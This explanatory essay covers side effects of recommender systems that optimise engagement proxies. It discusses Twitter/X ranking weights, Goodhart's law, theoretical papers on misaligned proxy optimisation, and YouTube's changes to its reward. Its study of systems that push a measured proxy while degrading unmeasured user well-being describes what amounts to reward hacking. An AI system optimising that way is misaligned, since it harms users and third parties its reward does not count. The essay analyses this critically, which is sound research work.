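# Unmeasured side effects of recommender systems that optimise a proxy reward

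## What does a recommender system optimise, and what does it leave out?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. Recommenders select the posts at the top of a Facebook feed and the films in the top rows of Netflix, and others select songs, news stories and products. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace the modern versions to the "collaborative filtering" of the 1990s. Most recommenders still work by finding patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually doesn't need a query, which is an advantage for news because people can't search for an event they haven't heard of.

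A recommender ranks items by a score, and it is trained or tuned to maximise a number called its reward. A platform has no direct record of whether a post informed somebody or spoiled their evening, but it does record clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, together called engagement. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. Engagement ranking orders items by the engagement they are predicted to receive from the user. A side effect here is any consequence of the optimisation that the reward does not include. The worry about side effects is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody makes it a target.

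### From a pool of posts to a feed

A large platform holds far more posts than it could score at every visit, so the software first uses methods that need little computation to cut the pool to perhaps a few thousand candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Twitter's *the-algorithm*, the code the company released in 2023, included a small "light ranker" that sorted posts in the search index and a neural network, the "heavy ranker", that scored the remaining candidates.

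A machine-learning model then makes its predictions. Engineers train it on records of what users did with earlier posts, and for each candidate it estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. These are separate estimates, so the platform still has to turn a row of probabilities into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

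score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The probabilities come from data. The weights come from people at the company, who decide how much a comment should count against a like.

The system sorts posts by score, and a re-ranking step then adjusts the list. This step may remove posts the user has already seen, spread out posts by the same author, or make room for advertisements.

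Lastly, the company chooses between versions of the system by A/B test. Randomly chosen users get the new version while the others keep the old one. After some days or weeks, the staff compare the two groups on the company's headline measures, such as time spent or the number of people who come back, and usually keep the version that did better. Optimisation therefore happens twice. The software puts the highest-scoring post on top, and the staff adjust the weights, models and filters until the headline measures rise. If a harm shows up in neither the score nor the headline measures, the test gives the staff no reason to stop a launch.

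An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the ranking. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 0.20 chance of a like from this user and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores (0.20 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.30. An angry political post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a comment, so it scores (0.05 × 1) + (0.06 × 10) = 0.65. The political post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the staff lower the weight of a comment to 3, the two posts tie at 0.23, and below 3 the photo ranks higher, even though the user and the posts are the same. Facebook made this kind of choice in 2018, when it decided to weight comments well above likes. The score also treats congratulatory and insulting comments the same.

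### The formulas that Twitter and X published

Outsiders mostly have to guess at such weights, but on 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights for the ten behaviours that its heavy ranker predicted. No major social media platform had published its engagement formula before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He explained that Twitter keeps the weights outside the code because it changes them so often. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported. Twitter revised the weights almost at once, and in the new list, which appears in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation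 Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, a reply counted as much as 13.5 retweets.

Later releases from Twitter, now X, were for a while less informative on this point. X published new code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that outsiders could see the system's structure but not how it weighted different kinds of content. Researchers made the same complaint in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The May 2026 documentation in xAI's *x-algorithm* describes a single transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that scores posts from both followed accounts and strangers. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, which helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* treated as the main news, but that claim concerned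 the model's inputs. The weights in the sum were still constants entered by hand in a configuration file, and X published them on 13 August 2026.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, went through the new figures. They look like this beside the revised weights of 2023, with the older value for a report taken from helloai:

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
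|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Among the familiar actions in 2026, copying a link to share the post had the largest positive weight, at 20. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, and pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2.

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has collected. Many readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect.

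X's engagement ranking does take account of annoyance, though, if the annoyed user is likely to press a button such as the one for reporting a post. X weights likes and replies in the same 1-to-10 ratio as the invented example. With X's weights, the photo scores 0.15 and the political post 0.325. If the model also predicted a chance of more than about 1 in 1,300 that this user would report the political post, the photo would rank first.

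JOPR, an independent blogger, used AI to trace the August code in more detail in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and the figures agree with Antipov's on likes, replies, copied links and reports. JOPR counted about sixty predictions, where Twitter had used ten. After summing the weighted predictions, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and of the third by 0.4375, multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and reorders the list to spread out similar posts. The model scores each post independently, so the ranking takes the make-up of the whole feed into account mainly through these adjustments. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule violations.

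X's use of viewing time shows how a recommender's reward can change. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter did not seem to predict whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, because people stare at trash they would never endorse. By August 2026 X did predict viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 predicted seconds would count as much as one certain like. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that finds posts people will read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* cautioned that the weights of the new predictions and the state of the rollout are unknown. People may read a post to the end because it explains something carefully or because it provokes them.

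### Ranking and the rest of the product

Musk presented the change alongside a chart of rising "user active seconds". Nobody outside X has verified the figures, and even if they are right, they don't show on their own that the ranking caused the increase. Time on an app also depends on notifications, on autoplay, and on endless scrolling, which removes the stopping point at the bottom of a page. A company could keep all of these and show posts in date order, or drop them all and still rank by engagement. Stray and colleagues make the general point that recommenders and social media are not the same thing, and that the effects of social media depend on many design decisions besides the selection of content.

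A study that pays people to leave a platform removes the ranking, notifications, autoplay and friends' posts together, so we can learn little from it about the effect of the ranking alone. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one (posts from followed accounts, newest first) isolates that effect much better. However, switching to the chronological feed usually changes the order of posts and also removes those from accounts the user doesn't follow.

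### What engagement ranking achieves

The best case for engagement ranking is that it helps people find things they go on to choose. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated the size of this benefit at Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026). They built a statistical model of how two million American users chose among roughly 7,000 titles, then simulated what those users would have watched under other recommenders. In the simulations, random recommendations cut engagement by 16%, showing everybody the most popular titles cut it by 12%, and going back to matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used a decade earlier, cut it by 4%. (Matrix factorisation represents each user and each title as a short list of numbers and compares the lists to predict a match.) Popularity ranking and matrix factorisation also narrowed the range of titles people watched.

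These are simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment in which Netflix raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did switch to.

The study also suggests that recommenders do more than push titles at people. Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. About 51% of that difference arises because they were already more likely to watch it, and 42% because the recommendation affects them more than it would affect other people. Only 7% comes from simply showing someone the title. Moderately popular titles gain the most.

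The researchers who worked at Netflix hold a financial stake in the company, and Aridor was a paid contractor there. Even so, they acknowledge that their result is limited to engagement, and they decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. The numbers also may not apply to a social feed. Netflix counts subscribers as engaged when they watch a film or series for a set number of minutes, which seems a better sign that they wanted it than an angry reply to a post.

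### What the reward leaves out

Inferring that people got more of what they wanted because they watched more assumes that behaviour shows what people want. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is what a user says they want when asked. The two often agree, but they differ in familiar cases, such as when somebody watches clips until two in the morning but would have said at ten that they meant to sleep.

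Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the error is biased towards fast, emotional reactions. These are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. Her paper is theoretical, and she proposes this as a mechanism to be tested. She recommends measuring behaviour, preference and value separately, and asking users about their considered preferences.

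Platforms have begun to ask users what they want to see. With Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook users can type what they want more or less of, and the company combines the text with what it infers from their likes, comments and viewing. Relying on stated preferences also has problems. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls, which change nothing, can raise satisfaction, and they give the example of a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos.

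Even a perfect reading of what the user wants would leave gaps in the reward, and they come about in different ways.

Nobody measures some of the effects that recommender systems have on people. X's code can estimate how long a person will look at a post, but a log of taps and viewing time does not show whether they believed a false claim in it or felt worse about their own body afterwards. It also does not show how the effect of seeing twenty alarming posts in a row differs from the effect of seeing one. Measuring these effects often requires surveys or research outside the app.

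Other effects are measured but given no weight in the ranking. In a minor example from the August code, X predicts whether a user will dwell on a post at all, but gives that prediction a weight of zero (the number of seconds counts separately). Survey answers are a more important example. X's code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for a survey when there is one, but a company may collect such answers for years without deciding to use them to rank posts.

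The remaining effects come later or involve people other than the viewer. Each prediction in the sum concerns one viewer and one post, within a short time. The sum therefore omits users who leave a year later because the feed bored them, and people without accounts who are harmed by a rumour that spread through it. Stray and colleagues count non-users among those whose values the design should serve, and note that current recommenders struggle with long-term outcomes even where the business depends on those outcomes, as with subscriptions.

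A/B tests do not easily catch these effects either. A two-week test cannot show what happens after a year. The two groups also share one network, so if the new ranking makes its users ruder, people on the old ranking receive rude replies too. Both groups get worse, and the comparison between them understates the damage. Catching such effects requires longer experiments, or experiments that assign whole communities to one version or the other.

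A recommender system does not necessarily harm what its reward leaves out. A feed tuned for comments may also show people a flood warning or a local job, benefits that the reward does not count. Harm occurs only if the posts that raise the score also tend to make an uncounted outcome worse.

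## Why would optimising a proxy damage what it leaves out?

Economists studied this problem in the workplace long before recommender systems ranked social feeds. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher, for example, can drill pupils for a standardised test or encourage their curiosity. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, time spent on curiosity reduces the teacher's expected bonus, so the teacher will probably spend less time on it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both tasks may do better to pay a small bonus or a flat salary. This result depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If work on one makes the other easier, a bonus for test scores can help both.

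A feed has limited slots, just as a teacher has limited time, so each post shown keeps another out. If the reward counts only engagement, the recommender will drop an informative post whenever another post is likely to get more comments.

Goodhart's law is the more general observation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording about measures and targets became popular through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four ways in which it can happen. The examples from feeds are invented:

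- Regressional: a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. The most-clicked headline of the day is probably quite good, but it probably also owes something to luck or to a misleading phrase.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Somebody who watches a channel for twenty minutes may like it more than somebody who watches for five. Somebody who watches for nine hours may be unwell.
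- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts, and yet provoking strangers into commenting won't make them friends.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it, as when a page asks its followers to "comment YES below".

All four can occur in the same feed, but we can't tell from the classification how much damage to expect or whether the gains from optimising might outweigh it.

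### A feed with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when the damage must outweigh the gains. In its model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and a human's utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each has a minimum value. The human gives a machine a proxy goal that counts only some of the attributes. The machine changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

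In one example, the designer of a recommender cares about ad revenue, the quality of interactions, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Because the values are squared, each further increase in one of them uses up more of the 100 than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while going from 7 to 8 uses 15. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer rewards the system only for ad revenue and interaction quality.

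Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that no attribute can fall below 0. If the two rewarded attributes rise together and the other two fall together, the feed passes through these states:

| | Ad revenue | Interaction quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
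|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first. Ad revenue and interaction quality start low and are easy to raise, so giving up one unit of diversity gains more than one unit of revenue. When all four quantities are at 5, the trade is even. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls to below its starting value.

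The total starts to fall from its best value when the proxy passes 10, or 71% of its maximum, but it doesn't drop below its starting value until the proxy passes 14, or 99% of the maximum. Suppose the company stops at 6.5, 6.5, 2.8 and 2.8, where the total is 18.6. An experiment comparing this feed with the chronological one would correctly show that ranking had made things better overall, even though the company had pushed the proxy past the point where the total was highest.

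If the reward also counts diversity, the three measures it counts each end at 5.77, and well-being still falls to 0. But the total is 17.3, which is higher than at the start, so an incomplete proxy does not guarantee an overall loss in this example.

### When is a loss certain?

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if the state settles, each unmeasured attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose the feed settled while well-being, which the proxy does not measure, was still above its floor. Lowering well-being a little would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and spending that budget on ad revenue would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its maximum, so the feed cannot have settled there.

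Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this isn't necessarily bad. In the feed that rewards three attributes, the total has gone up even though well-being is at its minimum.

Theorem 2 gives the condition for a loss. A state is acceptable if it is possible and its utility is at least some chosen level. The condition is that the acceptable states form a compact set for every choice of level, however low. Here that means roughly that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the state stays acceptable. If the condition holds, then for every chosen level and every proxy that omits an attribute, there is some floor low enough that full optimisation ends at or below that level. If it fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete proxy and a way of maximising it that keeps bringing utility back to an acceptable level.

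We can see why the condition works by starting from the acceptable state with the highest proxy, which exists by compactness. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute, if that attribute isn't already at its floor, and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher proxy than any acceptable state, so it isn't acceptable. A machine that maximises the proxy must therefore end up in an unacceptable state, whatever algorithm it uses.

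In practice, the condition comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The theorem applies if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold.

In the feed in the table, the total never ends below 14.1. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being from 0 down to −1 would use up budget instead of freeing it. A different constraint removes this limit on the loss. Suppose an attribute with value *x* uses *e*<sup>*x*</sup> of a budget of 4, and all four attributes start at 0, which is the best possible state, with a total of 0. If everything except well-being is then rewarded, the final total is −0.4 when well-being can fall to −1, −9.1 when it can fall to −10, and −99.1 when it can fall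 to −100. The three rewarded attributes together never gain more than 0.87, because lowering well-being frees almost no budget once it is far below zero.

Omitting a single attribute can therefore cause a loss of any size, provided that attribute can fall far enough. Some attributes of a feed, such as diversity, probably can't. A feed with the least possible diversity shows only one kind of post, which is dull but does limited harm, whereas harm to a user's health can be much greater.

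### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy in the paper is to forbid the machine to change the attributes that the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the feed example, however, this rule also prevents all progress. The feed starts with its whole budget in use. With diversity and well-being each held at 7, ad revenue and interaction quality can't add up to more than the 2 they start with, so the total stays at 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of things constant.

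Their other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. A machine that can destroy an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one is safe only if somebody switches it off at once. They therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmeasured attribute only to free resources for a measured one. Theorem 3 then guarantees that small improvements in the proxy improve utility too, provided the proxy consists of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity.

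At the start of the feed example, a unit of budget spent on ad revenue or interaction quality adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity or well-being. So a reward based on the first two is the right one to begin with, even though it eventually spoils the feed. When all four attributes equal 5, a unit of budget adds the same utility wherever it is spent, and the designers should stop optimising or choose another reward. The guarantee also requires that the machine change the world slowly enough for people to react.

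Combining the two remedies can reach the best state. The designers reward the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, hold the others fixed, and then choose a new pair. Trading ad revenue against diversity takes the feed from 1, 1, 7 and 7 to 5, 1, 5 and 7, with a total of 18. Trading interaction quality against well-being then raises the total to 20. But this second step requires the designers to measure well-being, which they couldn't do. Even the simpler rule of rewarding whatever matters most requires them to know how much the unmeasured attributes matter and when they have fallen.

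A complete list of attributes would not be enough either. Neth objected that the original model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes altogether. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond by studying proxies that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They show that if a state is bad for people and no attribute in it can rise unless another falls, then some proxy of this kind leads to a state at least as bad.

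In the feed example, if ad revenue and interaction quality each have a weight of 10, and diversity and well-being each have a weight of 1, maximising the weighted sum takes the feed to about 7.0, 7.0, 0.7 and 0.7. The total of 15.5 is lower than at the start, even though the reward includes all four quantities. The equally weighted reward that left out well-being produced a total higher than at the start.

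Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they don't show that a designer is likely to choose one. In another of their results, the harmful proxy closely matches human values except for a narrow spike of approval at the worst possible state. They concede that training would not naturally produce this proxy.

### Mild and severe over-optimisation

Other theoretical work studies the errors in the proxy instead of attributes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, and ask what happens to the goal when only the options with the highest *M* are kept. The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large values occur. Height has a thin tail because nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

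If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normally distributed, and so is the goal, both have thin tails and the goal keeps improving under optimisation, although its correlation with the measure fades very slowly among the top scorers. If the discrepancy is exponential and the goal has a maximum, the goal improves and then levels off, after which further optimisation has no effect on it. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises at first and then falls back to what a random choice would have given. This happens because the highest scores come mostly from errors when huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure remains excellent under strong optimisation.

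Even a high correlation between proxy and goal can be too low to justify selecting only the top-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors follow a power law, selecting about the top half of the options requires a correlation of 0.9, selecting the top 14% requires 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. A recommender that shows 20 posts out of 2,000 candidates selects the top 1%.

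These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which seems unlikely in a feed. An insulting post may draw many comments because it is insulting, so the discrepancy would be largest for the worst posts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can be unlimited in such a case. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that dependence isn't always harmful. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more, optimising the proxy still improves the goal without limit, a case they call benign. They also construct a case in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and is largest where the goal is low. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum and, surprisingly, does so faster when the tail is lighter.

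So the theory allows anything from steady improvement to ruin, depending on the distributions involved. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring these distributions as future work.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a toy recommender to show that a heavy tail could arise. Each piece of content is a number, and the user is most satisfied by numbers near their current taste, which combines a lasting preference with what they have consumed so far. After each item, the user asks for something higher or lower, and the recommender steps in that direction. The researchers tried 100,000 settings for the size of the steps, running each for 100 rounds. They scored every setting with a test that underestimated how quickly consumption changes the user's taste.

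Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score (61,099) had a true score of only 986. The best available true score was 56,539.

Much of this collapse seems to come from the formula for satisfaction. An exact match is worth 100,000 points, and a miss of 0.1 is worth about 100. Few people's taste in videos can be that exacting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say the example isn't compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

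### Do real feeds fit the assumptions?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe content recommendation as perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from misaligned goals. Their theorems don't prove this, because they hold only under assumptions that real feeds meet to varying degrees.

The assumption of limited resources is reasonable for the slots on a screen, but a feed may not start with all of its resources in good use. A chronological feed may waste many slots on posts that nobody would miss. In the example, suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 5 and 5, where the squares add up to only 52. Ad revenue and interaction quality can then rise to 5 each without reducing diversity or well-being. Even full optimisation gives a total of 14.1, which is higher than the starting total of 12. The prediction of harm therefore depends partly on the unoptimised feed being good, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell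 assume. Some posts may also serve several purposes, like the teacher's tasks that support each other.

The assumption that a recommender fully optimises its proxy is stronger, because its predictions are imperfect and A/B tests only compare the versions staff thought to build. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study machines in general. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe. They also prove that limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results, much as stopping the feed at 5, 5, 5 and 5 does. But a company that keeps every change that raises its headline measure has no particular reason to stop at that point.

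Companies do revise their rewards, as Twitter and X did with the weight of a reply, whereas the theorems assume a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective were benign, and that designers could typically fix the problem by modifying the objective. But revision helps only if somebody notices the damage and wants to repair it. In the model, the human sees the whole state of the world and cares about all four attributes. A company that sees only its logs can't react to a fall in well-being, and one that cares only about ad revenue sees no mistake in the reward to correct.

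Users can also leave, and the threat of losing them limits how far anything they notice and care about can deteriorate. The theorem about unlimited loss requires that there be no such limit. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender argued in an online discussion that Netflix has a financial incentive to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing, so it is misaligned with its customers only if their own spending is misaligned with their interests. Another participant replied that YouTube's recommendations kept them watching for longer than they wanted, and that they had been trying to turn the recommendations off. Staying on a service is also a proxy for being well served by it. People may stay because their friends are there, or because they don't connect their poor sleep with the app, and someone harmed by another person's feed can't cancel that person's account.

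*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates both a world without an exit and one with competition. The users are points in a network who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who earn more. A user with a defecting neighbour can ask the recommender for a new contact, and the number of replaced contacts is the measure of engagement. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise engagement and others to maximise the final number of cooperators.

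The engagement maximisers generally left few cooperators. Only users with bad contacts want new ones, so a recommender that gives users good contacts gets less engagement. Among the simple rules that Carvalho tested, recommending defectors produced the most replacements and recommending cooperators produced the fewest. The exception was in networks of 30 users, where the best engagement maximiser left about half the population cooperating, which was high compared with the simple rules.

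In the experiments with competition, users could also copy the recommender of a neighbour who was doing better. Carvalho started a new recommender with 10% of 1,000 users, while the rest found contacts through their existing neighbours. The engagement maximiser's share of users fell to 7.5%, while the share using the recommender that suggested cooperators grew to 57%. The latter was also adopted by more than half of a population that began with the engagement maximiser.

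Carvalho could not train recommenders on networks this large, so he used simple rules instead, and his "engagement maximiser" suggested people at random. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about software built to retain users. His users also learn which recommender works better from their neighbours' earnings, a comparison real users rarely have. Carvalho himself suggests that a recommender might treat people well until it dominates and then exploit them.

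### A forum argument and its correction

Some people treated the harm as established before there was enough evidence to show it. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon claimed that maximising clicks and viewing time had produced extremely addictive software, with side effects on relationships, thinking and politics. They argued that making recommenders serve users' values was among the best causes for effective altruists, who try to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Their strongest argument was that this work would later help control much more powerful AI.

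One estimate of the direct harm started from the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human life per year. If better recommenders could make this time 1% better, the loss from the current ones was equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. The hours came from the companies' figures, but the 1% was a guess, and a note on the calculation expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

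A commenter, Rohin, then checked the four links cited as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles and two to studies. One study was about what people believed about Facebook's algorithm. The other connected phones with reduced cognitive capacity, which email could have caused just as easily. On 18 October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post accepting the criticism and calling the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders "quite weak and speculative". They maintained that their main argument didn't strongly depend on that evidence.

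Rohin thought the gap mattered more than that. He wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless either. But a change to software with billions of users will have large effects, and people who haven't identified a specific harm can't tell whether the change will make things better or worse. One of his examples was a recommender trained on what people say, on reflection, they should have watched. Their answers might leave out everything that was merely fun, and they might then stop using the recommender.

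## What happened when platforms changed the reward?

YouTube and Facebook have each replaced the main quantity their recommenders maximise, and enough of their reasoning is public to compare it with the theory.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's suggestions and search results originally favoured videos that attracted views, and a view starts with a click. In YouTube's 2021 account of the system, Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the recommender for more than a decade, gave the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a promising title and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video and finds another person doing the same, but both videos count as successes if the reward is based on clicks.

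In 2012 YouTube switched its reward to watch time, first for suggested videos in March and then for search ranking later that year. In a post explaining the change, YouTube complained of "cleavage thumbnails" and said it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. It treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said it would also bring video makers more revenue. By the company's own account, views immediately fell 20%, and watch time rose.

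Video makers were already trying to exploit the new reward. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would work.

But watch time includes hours that people regret, and Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) reported a complaint, made by some of YouTube's own staff as well as by outsiders, that rewarding watch time favoured bizarre and offensive videos. It also reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build the recommender, so a flaw in the metric would affect both.

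YouTube's next reward drew on surveys. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so a model predicts the answers they would have given. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the model's training to check its predictions. The change took time. The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) reported that the company had introduced a measure called "quality watch time" within the previous two years and was still deciding how it should work.

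Surveys can detect regret but not falsehoods that viewers believe. Goodrow gave the example of a person who reports being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. If the recommender predicted that person's ratings perfectly, it would show them more such videos.

### The demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false claims about the 11 September attacks. The change would apply to less than 1% of the videos on the site. These videos would stay online, and subscribers might still have them recommended.

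YouTube corrected its ranking using judgements from people outside the ranking system. Up to nine evaluators judge each sampled video, and a model trained on their judgements extends them to the rest of the site. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported in December 2019 that the company had made more than 30 changes, and that American watch time of the demoted videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by an average of 70%. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with the time when the demotion began, and excludes recommendations of channels that the viewer already subscribes to.

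Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, independently checked the claim. Every day for 15 months, they collected the videos that YouTube suggested after the latest uploads of about 1,080 news and information channels, using no account or viewing history. A classifier then estimated whether each video promoted a conspiracy theory, based on the video's text and comments. In a test, 78% of the videos it flagged did promote one, and it flagged 86% of all the videos that did.

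Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at the end of 2018 and about 3% at the start of June 2019, a fall that roughly matches YouTube's figure. But when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rose again after May, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than at the time of the announcement. The three topics YouTube had publicly named were rare, while other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. The researchers suspected that the named topics got closer scrutiny.

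The demotion may also have moved some attention to similar videos. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) studied links shared on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement, comparing sharing afterwards with a forecast from the earlier trend. Sharing of known conspiracy videos and of videos from a set of politically extreme channels declined on both sites. But on Reddit, people shared more videos from channels that specialise in conspiracy content. These included many videos that the classifier had not flagged, so producers or their audiences may have shifted to less blatant material. The study had no randomised comparison, and YouTube doesn't publish a list of the videos it demotes, so other events could explain the increase.

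YouTube maintains that it never had a commercial reason to promote borderline videos. Goodrow said that they were not more engaging on average and that advertisers avoided them. He also reported that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not demoting them. If that is right, the recommender had been reducing watch time as well as quality. But these results are averages over all viewers, and YouTube's ranking is personalised, so a flat-Earth video that bores almost everyone can still be the best way to keep one particular viewer watching.

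### Did the recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos?

The most serious accusation was that YouTube drew people step by step from ordinary videos into extremism, a path critics called a rabbit hole. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

Early research seemed to support her. In Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022), six of the seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender, though "implicated" is a broad term. One of the six found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, which shows that viewers could reach them but not whether many did.

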